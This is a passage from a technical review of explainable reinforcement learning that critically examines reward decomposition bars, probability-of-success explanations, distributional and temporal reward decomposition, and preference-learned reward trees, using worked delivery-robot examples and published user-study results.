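In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play Pacman, each with different priorities. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. For each pair of reward components, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it prioritized both equally.

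The researchers recruited 164 people online for each study. After removing those who were inattentive or too quick, they analysed data from 127 people for Highway and 159 for Pacman. They randomly assigned participants to four conditions. Two conditions used a random sample of the agent's play, and the other two used HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out moments when the agent's Q-values depend most on which action it takes. One condition in each pair included reward bars.

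| Comparison of correct answers | Highway | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample: bars against no bars | Bars better (U = 736, p = 0.014) | Bars better (U = 1187, p < 0.001) |
| HIGHLIGHTS: bars against no bars | Bars better (U = 571, p = 0.018) | Bars better (U = 1332, p < 0.001) |
| No bars: HIGHLIGHTS against random sample | No significant difference | HIGHLIGHTS better (U = 935, p = 0.002) |
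| Bars: HIGHLIGHTS against random sample | No significant difference | No significant difference |

U is the statistic of the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups' scores. The benefit of bars appeared in both environments and with both ways of choosing scenes, which makes it fairly convincing. However, people with bars saw still images while the others watched short videos, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bars.

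Septon and colleagues determined the correct answers about the Pacman agents' preferences by watching the agents' actions and Q-values over several games. The bars showed the same kind of Q-values, so participants could answer correctly by finding the tallest bar. That bar could be a poor forecast, because these agents used HRA, whose component values need not match the rewards the agent will receive. The Pacman result therefore shows that people can read an agent's predictions, but it gives no evidence that they can judge their accuracy.

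People had more trouble when two priorities were close. For the driving agent that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, 55 per cent of answers were right with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, and 44 per cent with bars and a random sample. Without bars, the figures were 26 and 18 per cent. One Pacman agent had nearly equal Q-values for eating ghosts and eating ordinary pills, and participants in every condition scored 31 per cent or lower, about the same as guessing among three answers. Small gaps like these are the most likely to disappear or reverse if the agent is retrained. A cautious participant might answer that the agent cared about both equally, but that would count as a wrong answer.

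Reward bars made people more accurate but not much more confident or satisfied, so a designer who relied on users' ratings would have missed most of the benefit.

### More components, more work

Both the driving and the Pacman agents had only three or four reward components. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a wide range of techniques for explaining reward functions of different complexity. As the number of reward features grew, people reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Direct reward information worked at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Among the other techniques, abstractions of the reward supported understanding best, and in complex settings they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings.

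These were explanations of the reward function, so the results may not carry over to Q-values. Still, the results suggest caution about adding numbers to a display. Putting an interval on each of the 24 bars in the strategy game would add 48 endpoints. Using an RDX or MSX, or merging components, would leave fewer bars to mark.

### Q-values or chances of success

Another difficulty for readers is that a Q-value has no natural unit. The side street's 5.39 combines time, battery, delivery and safety in points that the designers chose. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, proposed giving users the probability of success instead, meaning the chance that the robot will complete its task after taking an action. They offered three ways to calculate it. The robot can count how often an action was part of a successful run, or it can learn the probability alongside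 its Q-values by recording a 1 for success and a 0 for failure. The third way converts the Q-value directly:

P = 1 + ½ log₁₀(Q / R)

R is the reward for completing the task. Results outside 0 to 1 are set to the nearest limit. Another factor, omitted here, accounts for random movement. The formula treats a Q-value as roughly the final reward, discounted once for each remaining step. It therefore measures the distance to the goal, on a scale chosen to give results similar to those of the other two methods.

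For the delivery robot, with R = 10, the formula gives a probability of 87 per cent for the side street and 85 per cent for the square. The true probability is 100 per cent for each, because both routes always deliver the parcel. The formula wrongly counts delays, battery use and near-collisions as a risk of failure. Reporting the true probabilities would not explain the choice to the user either, because they are the same for both routes.

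The three methods can also give different estimates. In a simulated building where one move usually took the robot out through an exit and ended the task, their estimates of that move's chance of success were 4.76, 14.60 and 22.67 per cent.

A more serious problem is that figures from early in training can mislead. The building had two symmetric routes to the goal, one to the left and one to the right. After 50 training runs, the counting method gave 70.46 per cent for going right and 48.09 per cent for going left. In a second experiment, with some random movement added, it gave 51.02 per cent for right and 68.99 per cent for left. Cruz and colleagues attribute this reversal to the route the robot had explored first, and after 300 runs the figures for the two routes were similar in both experiments. An explanation based on the figures after 50 runs would therefore have reflected the robot's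 limited experience rather than a real difference between the routes. Cruz and colleagues warn that a plausible but wrong explanation could lead to unjustified trust.

The 2020 paper tried the wording only in a small demonstration with a user. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, then tested it in an online trial with 228 people and analysed the ratings from 183 of them. Each participant saw eight robot actions and rated the usefulness of each explanation from 0 to 10. For each action, the explanation was randomly assigned to use either a Q-value or a probability. The 84 people who reported little or no expertise in machine learning gave Q-values an average of 1.94 and probabilities 7.56. The 22 who considered themselves experts gave Q-values an average of 7.33 and probabilities 8.36.

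The published significance tests compare each set of ratings with the midpoint of the scale, not the two wordings with each other. But among non-experts, the gap between the two wordings is about twice the standard deviation of either set, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The meaning of the ratings is less clear. In one scenario the robot had moved right, and participants read either that this action had a Q-value of 0.621 or that it had an 89.7 per cent probability of reaching the table. The formula converts the first number into the second, so non-experts were apparently rating the same estimate in two units. The trial did not measure comprehension or trust, and participants did not have to act on what they read. It shows that people prefer percentages, but a percentage calculated from an inaccurate Q-value is also inaccurate.

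For future work, the 2020 paper suggests a separate probability for each reward component. That could suit safety better than time or battery use, because "no near-collision" is a clear definition of success. But component probabilities don't add up to an overall probability the way component Q-values add up to a total, so readers could no longer check whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

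### What exact bars leave untested

Since none of the reward bars had an interval, these experiments offer only indirect evidence about showing uncertainty. The workload results are the most relevant, but they could support opposite predictions. Intervals might overwhelm people who already struggle with 24 exact bars, or they might save effort by showing which bars are too unreliable to consider.

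Anderson and colleagues scored people on predicting and describing the agent, and Septon and colleagues scored them on naming its priorities. Someone who believed every bar could do well on either task even if the bars were bad forecasts, so these scores don't show whether people know when to doubt a bar. An experiment on uncertainty would need some bars that the researchers know are unreliable, and a decision in which people do better by discounting them. The agent in the strategy game already had such bars, but nobody asked the participants whether they would follow its advice.

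## Reward predictions spread over outcomes and over time

The delivery robot's Q-value for the square is 5.1, the average of nine crossings in ten that return 7.1 and one in ten that returns −12.9. A reward bar shows only this average, so readers can't see how the returns vary or when the rewards will arrive. Distributional reward decomposition predicts how likely each possible return is, and temporal reward decomposition predicts how much reward will arrive at each future step. Readers could easily mistake either prediction for the agent's confidence, but neither measures how well the model has been trained.

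### From an average to a distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole probability distribution of the return. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as a random variable Z(s, a), whose mean is the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = E[Z(s, a)]

The learning rule resembles Q-learning, but it corrects a distribution instead of a number:

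Z(s, a) should have the same distribution as r + γ Z(s′, a⁺)

As before, a⁺ is the action the agent would really take next. The agent takes its predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies its values by γ, adds the reward just received and moves its current prediction towards the result. The C51 algorithm (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) stores each distribution as probabilities on a grid of 51 fixed values. The multiplication and addition move these values off the grid, so C51 divides each one's probability between the nearest grid values.

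For the square, a well-trained network would put 90 per cent on 7.1 and 10 per cent on −12.9. For the side street, it would put everything on 5.39. Théate and Ernst use this extra detail to choose actions. They score each action by a mixture of its Q-value and its tail, such as the average of its worst few per cent of returns:

U(s, a) = α Q(s, a) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst returns)

Suppose near-collisions happen on 8 per cent of crossings. The square then has the higher Q-value, 5.5 against 5.39, but its worst 5 per cent of trips average −12.9. With α = 0.99, the square scores 5.32, so the robot takes the side street. An RDX built from Q-values compares only averages, so it would show the robot choosing an action that is 0.11 points worse and omit the reason, which is the square's worst trips. Théate and Ernst argue that learning the distribution makes decisions easier to interpret,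 and explaining the choices of an agent that avoids risk requires that distribution.

The distribution still shows only randomness in the environment. The chart for the square would look the same whether the model estimated the one-in-ten risk from 20 crossings or from 2,000.

### Adding distributions together

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) combined this approach with reward decomposition in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent receives only the total reward and has to work out how to split it into parts, which they call channels. The network first turns the game screen into a set of features. For each channel, it multiplies those features by learned numbers specific to that channel, then outputs a distribution of the channel's return for every action. Lin and colleagues tried two channels with 25 values each and three channels with 17 each, to keep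 the network about as large as one with 51 values.

The distribution of the total comes from a convolution. For each possible total v, this takes every pair of channel returns that add up to v, multiplies their probabilities and sums the products:

P(Z₁ + Z₂ = v) = Σ P(Z₁ = k) × P(Z₂ = v − k), summed over every k

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two returns are independent. Suppose each is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance. Their total then depends on how they go together:

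| Relation between the two returns | Total of 0 | Total of 1 | Total of 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Perfectly opposed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly matched | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Convolution gives a variance of 0.5 in all three cases because it leaves out a covariance term. A covariance was also missing for errors in reward bars, but this one describes variation in future outcomes rather than errors in the model.

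Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the returns from different channels usually aren't independent. They built another network that doesn't assume independence and lets each channel's distribution depend on the others. With three channels, this network needs 4, 16 and 64 probabilities, and it played much worse than the simpler version. They believe the simpler version did better because it has more samples to learn from.

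That is a good reason to assume independence when training an agent to play, but it doesn't show that the predicted spread is right. The agent picks the action with the highest mean, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the parts are independent. An agent could therefore choose well even if its predicted variance were wrong for every total.

The assumption can also distort the channels themselves, because the main training loss compares only the combined distribution with its target. Suppose two channels are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, but always opposite, so that their total is always 1. The variances of independent channels add up, so a convolution can produce a certain total only if both channels are certain too. A network that got both channels right would therefore get the total wrong, and training towards the correct total would push the channels towards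 fixed values, such as 0.5 each. A display would then show both channels as certain, even though each is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

### Channels without names

Many splits can produce the same total. For example, adding 1 to every return in one channel and subtracting 1 from every return in the other changes nothing the agent can observe. Lin and colleagues say that the individual channel rewards are arbitrary. To avoid useless splits, such as two equal halves, they add a second term to the loss. This term favours splits in which the best action for each channel leads to a different predicted distribution of total returns.

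The resulting channels can still be meaningful. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine earns points for shooting sharks and rescuing divers. One of the two channels predicted more reward when the submarine was near the surface, rescuing divers and refilling its oxygen, and the other when it was shooting sharks. When Lin and colleagues used only the second channel to choose actions, the submarine attacked aggressively and soon died from lack of oxygen. In results averaged over three training runs, their agents with two or three channels also outperformed Rainbow, a strong extension of C51, on the six Atari games they tested.

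However, people chose the names "oxygen" and "sharks" after watching the agent play. The network itself outputs two numbered channels, and a label that fits one scene may not fit another. This also makes it harder to estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble. One network's channel 1 may correspond to another's channel 2, or to a mixture of both, so somebody would have to match the channels before measuring how much the networks disagree. A designer who already has named reward components could avoid the naming problem by training one distribution on each, but adding the distributions would still require knowing how the components depend on each other.

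Even with correct names, the spread may not come only from chance in the environment. Lin and colleagues point out that agents usually make some random moves during training, and these can widen the predicted spread, just as they exaggerated the losses in the strategy game's reward bars.

### Splitting a Q-value by time step

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the Q-value by time instead. In its example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. They don't show that the drone gets all 4 points on the fifth step if it goes up, but earns 1 point on each step from the second to the fifth if it goes down.

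Temporal reward decomposition gives a separate prediction for each of the next N steps and one more for everything afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + … + γ^(N−1) E[r_N] + (expected discounted reward after step N)

This split follows from the definition of the Q-value as the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even if the rewards depend on one another, so the rewards can be separated one at a time without changing the total. After N steps, the last term contains all the remaining rewards. Unlike the convolution, this split doesn't assume independence. The Q-value can be calculated from the separate predictions, but they can't be recovered from it.

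At the junction, with a near-collision on one crossing in ten, the robot's discounted predictions are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | −1 | −0.9 | 7.29 | 5.39 |
| Square | −3 | 8.1 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Difference | +2 | −9 | +7.29 | +0.29 |

The bars for steps 2 and 3 are much larger than the one for safety, although they mostly show the same parcel arriving one step later. In the RDX by component, that delay accounts for only 0.9 points. Towers and colleagues found a similar pattern in Seaquest when they compared firing with doing nothing. The difference between the two sets of predictions had one spike up and one spike down, and then the predictions converged. They inferred that an agent that didn't fire now would probably fire soon afterwards. A reader needs to look at such spikes together, because either one alone suggests a large gain or loss.

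The agent learns the whole list by using a shifted copy of its own predictions to form the targets. Its first prediction moves towards the reward it has just received. Its prediction for step 2 moves towards γ times the next state's prediction for step 1, its prediction for step 3 towards γ times the next state's prediction for step 2, and so on. The last term collects whatever is shifted beyond step N. All the targets use the same next action, a⁺, as in drQ. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum, with the ordinary Q-learning loss, did not recover the separate rewards.

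They retrained existing DQN agents in this way, using the original agents as teachers. In one set of runs with N = 25, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than their teachers: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms Pacman. Their total Q-values were also close to their teachers'. These checks show that the method preserves an agent's skill, but neither would detect a prediction that assigns the right amount of reward to the wrong step. A better check would compare the predictions for each step with the rewards the agent later received.

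Towers and colleagues built three kinds of explanation on these predictions, with N = 40. The first is a bar chart of expected reward by step. It peaked every 8 or 9 steps in a Space Invaders scene and every 15 steps in a Breakout scene, roughly as often as those agents could hit an alien or a brick. The second is a saliency map for a single future reward. In Breakout, the prediction for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. The third compares two actions step by step, as in the Seaquest example.

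### What an expected reward of 0.6 can mean

Towers and colleagues also read the bar chart as a measure of confidence. Their Atari agents learn from rewards limited to between −1 and 1. If a step can pay only 0 or 1, then with the discount removed,

E[r] = 0 × P(r = 0) + 1 × P(r = 1) = P(r = 1)

so an expected reward of 0.6 at step 12 is a 60 per cent chance of scoring. Towers and colleagues restrict this reading to rewards that are either zero or one fixed amount. In other settings, 0.6 could be a certain payment of 0.6, or an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 1. Grouping several steps into one bar, which the method allows for long tasks, also breaks the link with probability because a group can contain several rewards.

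Even when each bar is a probability, the chart does not show how rewards at different steps depend on each other. If five consecutive steps each have an expected reward of 0.2, the agent may be certain to score once without knowing exactly when, or it may have a 20 per cent chance of scoring five times in a row and otherwise score nothing. The chance of scoring at least once could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. In the Space Invaders scene, the first two peaks were sharp, but the later ones spread over several steps. Towers and colleagues took this to mean that the agent was less sure when those rewards would come. That is plausible for a game with regular shots, but it can't be established from the bars alone.

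All of this assumes that the predictions are accurate. A badly trained network can output 0.6 for an event that never happens. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a PhD thesis that develops the method further, includes a clear example of prediction error from a Breakout scene, where the agent predicted a reward of 1.03 for a step where the maximum reward was 1. Interpreting that value as confidence would give a 103 per cent chance of breaking a brick. The thesis also describes small, noisy values around zero, which Towers attributes to limited training.

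Retraining the network would help to separate these cases:

| What lies behind 0.6 at step 12 | Possible rewards at that step | Predictions from five retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| A certain payment | 0.6 every time | Close to 0.6 |
| A 60 per cent chance of scoring | 0 or 1 | Close to 0.6 |
| Too little training | Unknown | Perhaps 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 |

Towers and colleagues suggest that future work could predict a distribution of rewards for each step. This would distinguish a certain reward of 0.6 from a 60 per cent chance of a reward of 1. Detecting poor training still requires an ensemble or a comparison with the rewards actually received, because an undertrained network can also output a distribution.

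Putting the predictions into words can add further errors. The thesis uses the language model GPT-4o to summarise the charts for people without technical knowledge. Its prompts include an instruction to ignore values near zero as noise. In another Breakout scene, the highest expected reward was 0.27, or a 27 per cent chance of breaking a brick. The prompt included an explanation that these values were probabilities, but the summary still described the agent as likely to break a brick "with a high level of confidence". For one Space Invaders scene, summaries from three versions of the prompt placed the same peak at one, two and three steps ahead.

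### What people made of the charts

The thesis reports two user surveys, but only the second tested temporal reward decomposition. In the first, 26 student volunteers rated three kinds of video explanation and two kinds of saliency map for Atari agents. The videos showed how the agent had behaved in similar situations or while using the same skill, and one kind added a description of the skill. The videos' average ratings were between 3.3 and 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the saliency maps. The survey collected only opinions, so it could not show whether anyone understood the agents better.

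For the second survey, Towers trained four agents to play Ms Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a scene and an explanation of what one agent would do, then picked its goal from the four. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, which gave 400 answers per type.

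| Explanation | Correct answers | Average ease rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.23 |
| Chart and summary of future rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 |
| Sentence giving the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 |

The result for the reward charts is more than four standard errors above guessing, assuming the answers are independent. Most of the gain came from questions about the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Participants identified this agent about half the time but were right on only about 30 per cent of questions about the other three. Because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, someone who looked only at the sign would get every question about that agent right and a third of the others, for a total of 50 per cent. Participants scored below that, so the survey gives no evidence that they learned anything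 from the size or timing of the rewards.

Towers suggests that participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect reward patterns with goals. The ambiguity of expected rewards may also have contributed. The surviving agent was certain to earn 0.5 on every step. The dot-eating agent earned 1 every two or three steps, so if it couldn't predict which steps, its expected reward on each would be between 0.33 and 0.5. The two charts could then look much alike, even though one shows certain rewards and the other uncertain ones. Participants mistook the surviving agent for the dot-eating one 42 times and identified it correctly 27 times.

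According to the thesis abstract, people preferred its temporal explanations in both surveys, but this was true only of the videos. Participants gave the reward charts the lowest average ratings of the four explanation types for confidence, ease and understanding. These ratings were a poor guide to usefulness, since the charts led to more correct answers than either the next-action sentences or the saliency maps.

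People's confidence in individual answers also did not reliably indicate whether they were right. With the reward charts, participants who felt confident or very confident were right 37 per cent of the time, and those who felt unconfident or very unconfident were right 35 per cent. With the next-action sentences, the 48 answers people were most confident in were right only 21 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

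## Reward trees learned from human preferences

Reward trees give some indication of how far to trust a learned reward model, because each part of the model has its own variance. A chart of possible returns does not show how far to trust the model that predicted them. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) used human comparisons to fit reward models in the form of decision trees. A decision tree is a hierarchy of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one measurement with a threshold. The tests sort every combination of state and action into a leaf, and everything in a leaf earns the same reward. People can read the tests and rewards directly, so the reward model needs no separate explanation.

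Suppose the delivery robot's designers learn the penalty for driving close to pedestrians from people's comparisons of ten-step trips. A very small tree might test only whether a pedestrian is within 2 metres and have two leaves, "clear" and "crowded".

### From comparisons to fitness

Bewley and Lecue call a recorded run of behaviour a trajectory and its true quality its fitness. They link fitness to people's choices with a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It treats the fitness values as normally distributed:

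P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / s)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean fitness of the two trajectories, s is the standard deviation of the difference in fitness, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model has no counterpart to s. In Thurstone's model, a mean difference of 1 gives a probability of 84 per cent if s is 1, but only 63 per cent if s is 3.

Bewley and Lecue estimated fitness from people's answers. They turned each answer into a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which allows for mistakes, and at this stage assumed that s is 1 for every pair, a simplification known as Case V. A probability of 0.9 then implies a fitness difference of 1.28. The answers are seldom perfectly consistent, so the method finds the fitness values with the smallest squared error. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.9, the three differences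 can't all be 1.28. The values with the smallest squared error are 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C.

Bewley and Lecue also tried the Bradley-Terry model, but a single mistaken label often reordered the whole ranking. A follow-up paper, *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), switched to Bradley-Terry and found that the change made little difference.

### From fitness to leaves

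A verdict on a whole trip doesn't reveal which steps earned it. Bewley and Lecue spread each trajectory's fitness evenly over its T steps and average the results within each leaf:

leaf reward = Σ N_i (μ_i / T) / Σ N_i

leaf variance = Σ N_i (μ_i / T − leaf reward)² / Σ N_i

N_i is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in the leaf. Suppose four trips each contribute the same number of steps to the crowded leaf:

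| Trip | Distance from pedestrians | Speed | Fitness per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 2 metres | Slow | 0.2 |
| B | 1 to 2 metres | Fast | −0.4 |
| C | Under 1 metre | Slow | −0.6 |
| D | Under 1 metre | Fast | −1.2 |

The leaf's reward is −0.5 and its variance is 0.25.

The algorithm grows the tree by splitting leaves. It tries every measurement and every threshold that occurs in the data, then makes the split that leaves the smallest sum of squared deviations. Splitting the crowded leaf at a distance of 1 metre gives rewards of −0.1 and −0.9, each with a variance of 0.09. Splitting it by speed gives −0.2 and −0.8, each with a variance of 0.16, so the algorithm splits by distance.

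The algorithm grows the tree to at most 100 leaves, then prunes it by undoing the splits one at a time. It keeps the size that minimizes prediction error plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. As labels arrive, it re-estimates fitness, then grows and prunes the existing tree again. The agent trains only on the leaf rewards. The variances affect pruning and the choice of questions, but uncertainty about a leaf's reward gives the agent no incentive to avoid that leaf.

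### The variance of a whole trip

If a trip spends n steps in a leaf with reward r and variance v, then

trip total = Σ n r

trip variance = Σ n² v

with both sums running over all leaves. For a trip with three clear steps and seven crowded ones:

| Leaf | Steps | Reward per step | Variance | Contribution to total | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.36 |
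| Crowded | 7 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| Trip | 10 | | | −0.5 | 12.61 |

The step counts are squared because all seven crowded steps use the same estimate. If that estimate is 0.5 too high, the total is 3.5 too high. The crowded leaf accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, so a reader can see that more labels are needed there. Learning the clear leaf's reward exactly would only reduce the standard deviation of the total from 3.55 to 3.50.

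To compare two trips, the formula uses the differences in their step counts. Another trip, with five steps in each leaf, has a total of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.7. If the errors in the two totals were independent, Thurstone's model would give the original trip a 25 per cent chance of being better. But the trips share the same leaf estimates and differ by only two steps in each leaf, so the 3-point difference between their totals has a standard deviation of 1.08, and the chance is 0.3 per cent. As with reward bars, separate error bars on the totals would make a fairly clear comparison look doubtful.

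### What the leaf variance measures

A leaf's variance measures how much the trips passing through it differ, so more labels would not necessarily reduce it, contrary to what the advice to collect them assumes. With 400 trips in the same proportions as A to D, the crowded leaf would still have a variance of 0.25, although the standard error of its reward would fall from 0.25 to 0.025 if the trips' estimates are independent. The leaf variance therefore includes both epistemic uncertainty and real differences between situations that the tree groups together, and those differences call for a split rather than more labels.

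At the other extreme, a leaf that only one labelled trip has visited has a variance of zero, because there is no other trip to compare it with. The most poorly supported leaf in a tree can therefore look the most certain. *Reward Learning with Trees* includes such a leaf in a tree for a simulated aircraft that should follow another at a distance of 20. The leaf covers one time step from one flight, at a distance of more than 73. That flight was the eighth best in the data, and because its fitness was spread evenly over its time steps, this unpromising position got as much credit as any other in the flight. Bewley and colleagues don't calculate leaf variances, but the original formula would have given this leaf a variance of zero.

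Bewley and Lecue also treat errors in different leaves as independent, although their own method makes independence unlikely. If people overrate a trip, the mistake raises the reward of every leaf the trip visited. In the worked example, a correlation of ρ between the two leaves' errors would change the variance to 12.61 + 4.2ρ, which ranges from 8.41 to 16.81. Bewley and Lecue assumed independence partly for practical reasons. When they fitted all the leaves jointly, leaves visited only by very good or very bad trips got extreme rewards, sometimes because of a single step.

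### Choosing the next question

The variances help to decide which trips to show people next. Each trip gets an optimistic score:

u = trip total + λ × standard deviation of the total

with λ = 2 in all the experiments. As Bewley and Lecue define it, the chance of choosing a pair is proportional to the sum of its two scores, shifted so that the lowest-scoring available pair has no chance. The algorithm never repeats a pair, and after the first question at least one of the two trips must already have a label.

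For four trips through the clear and crowded leaves, the scores are:

| Clear steps | Crowded steps | Total | Standard deviation | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 10 | −5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Ranking the trips by uncertainty alone would reverse this order. If these were the only trips available to pair, 86 per cent of questions would include the all-clear trip, and none would compare the two most uncertain trips. The all-crowded trip would rank above the all-clear one only if λ were above 5.

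Bewley and Lecue chose optimism deliberately. It directs questions to trips whose fitness the model may overestimate, and it teaches the model to distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour, which an improving agent needs. This makes sense for training, but a designer who wants a more reliable explanation can't assume that the questions are about its least reliable part.

The score also doesn't account for how uncertain the comparison itself is. The algorithm can pair two trips with identical step counts, even though their predicted totals are equal whatever the leaf rewards are.

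### Experiments with people and programs

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, finding food in a maze with a lava zone, and driving a car around obstacles to a goal. Each run used 600 to 620 labels, which they equate to about an hour of human time. When a program supplied the labels by comparing true rewards, the resulting agents matched agents trained directly on those rewards in the pendulum and car tasks, and did slightly worse in the other two.

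They then surveyed 62 people, who each rated ten pairs of videos per task. Agents trained on these ratings did nearly as well as those trained on the program's labels in the pendulum and landing tasks, but the learned rewards were wrong in the maze and car tasks. Part of the problem in the car task was that the tree rewarded the car for facing away from the goal when it was far from it. Many successful recordings began with the car turning away to get round an obstacle, while many failures showed it driving straight at the goal and getting stuck. More labels on similar recordings would have strengthened this pattern, so even an accurate standard error could not have exposed the mistake, which a person found by reading the tree's rules.

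In a third experiment, one author was the only participant and labelled trips while the agent was learning. When the reward was fixed after 100 episodes, the agents in the maze and landing tasks gradually got worse, as measured by the true reward. Spreading the same number of labels over 300 and 190 episodes, respectively, largely solved the problem.

None of this shows that variance helps choose better questions. The survey's ratings were all collected before a tree was built, so its pairs were drawn at random. Bewley and Lecue think that periodic updates would have improved the results, but they don't report comparing variance-driven questions with random ones. The follow-up used random questions throughout and found them satisfactory.

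### The cost against neural networks

*Reward Learning with Trees* compared trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks: flying in formation, chasing another aircraft and approaching a runway. Each run used 1,000 labels from a program and 200 flights, and Bewley and colleagues repeated it ten times. They tested the original rule for splitting leaves and a new one that minimises the number of wrongly predicted preferences. Their main measure, the oracle regret ratio, is 0 for an agent that does as well as one trained on the true reward and 1 for an agent that acts at random. The medians were:

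| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative value means the agent did better than one trained on the true reward. With the new rule, using a tree lowered performance by 4 to 12 per cent of the gap between random and ideal performance, compared with 5 to 28 per cent for the original rule, which minimises the leaf variances. On the formation and landing tasks, trees with the new rule predicted the labels more accurately than the neural networks did but produced worse agents. A tree's accuracy in predicting people's choices is therefore not enough to predict how an agent trained on it will behave.

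The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough to read. For both kinds of model, performance fell markedly only when more than about 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, and training on a quarter of the usual data caused no major drop. But a program generated both the labels and the mistakes in them. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, leave tests with human experts to future work.

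### A few labels can change the tree

Leaf variances describe uncertainty about the rewards in a given tree, but the tests in that tree are estimates too. Suppose a few more labels reverse the order of trips B and C, so that B scores −0.6 per step and C scores −0.4. Splitting the crowded leaf by speed now fits better than splitting it by distance:

| | Original labels | After the new labels |
|---|---|---|
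| Test chosen | Closer than 1 metre? | Fast? |
| Reward for driving slowly, under 1 metre away | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation of that leaf | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The reward for driving slowly past a nearby pedestrian changes by 0.8 between the two trees, more than twice the standard deviation in either one. The stated reason also changes, from keeping a distance to keeping the speed down.

Real trees change in this way during training. In one maze run, the algorithm merged four leaves into one after the fourth batch of labels. Between the eighth and tenth batches, it split a leaf, merged it again and split it at a different threshold. The changes were improvements, since the final boundaries lined up almost exactly with the food. But a reader of an earlier tree would have had no warning that its tests might change. Bewley and Lecue also found that the final structure was sometimes quite sensitive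 to the penalty on leaves, which the designer chooses.

The original algorithm grows each new tree from the last one, and Bewley and colleagues found that it became stuck with poor initial trees. They instead regrew the tree from a single leaf after every update. The tree's structure still tended to settle as labels accumulated.

In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) replace the original method's hard tests with gradual ones, arguing that its simple thresholds don't scale to complex inputs such as images. In their trees, each test gives a probability of going left or right, and the reward can be an average over all the leaves. These probabilities show which side of a learned boundary an input falls on and how sharp that boundary is, not how confident the model is in the boundary itself. A tree can send an input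 left with 99 per cent probability at a boundary that would disappear if the tree were trained on slightly different labels.

Kalra and Brown also give an example of a missing test. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. Their training data came from random behaviour, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The resulting tree rewarded an upright pole but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. Leaf variance could not reveal this gap, because the tree had no separate leaf for a cart off the track.

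An ensemble of trees, each grown from resampled labels, would capture some of this uncertainty. In the robot example, it would show rewards ranging from −0.9 to −0.1 for driving slowly near a pedestrian. However, people would have to read many trees instead of one. A simpler display could show a single tree and mark each test with how often it appears across the ensemble, as suggested earlier for the MSX. Neither display would reveal the missing CartPole test if none of the recordings showed the cart leaving the track.

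### What people saw

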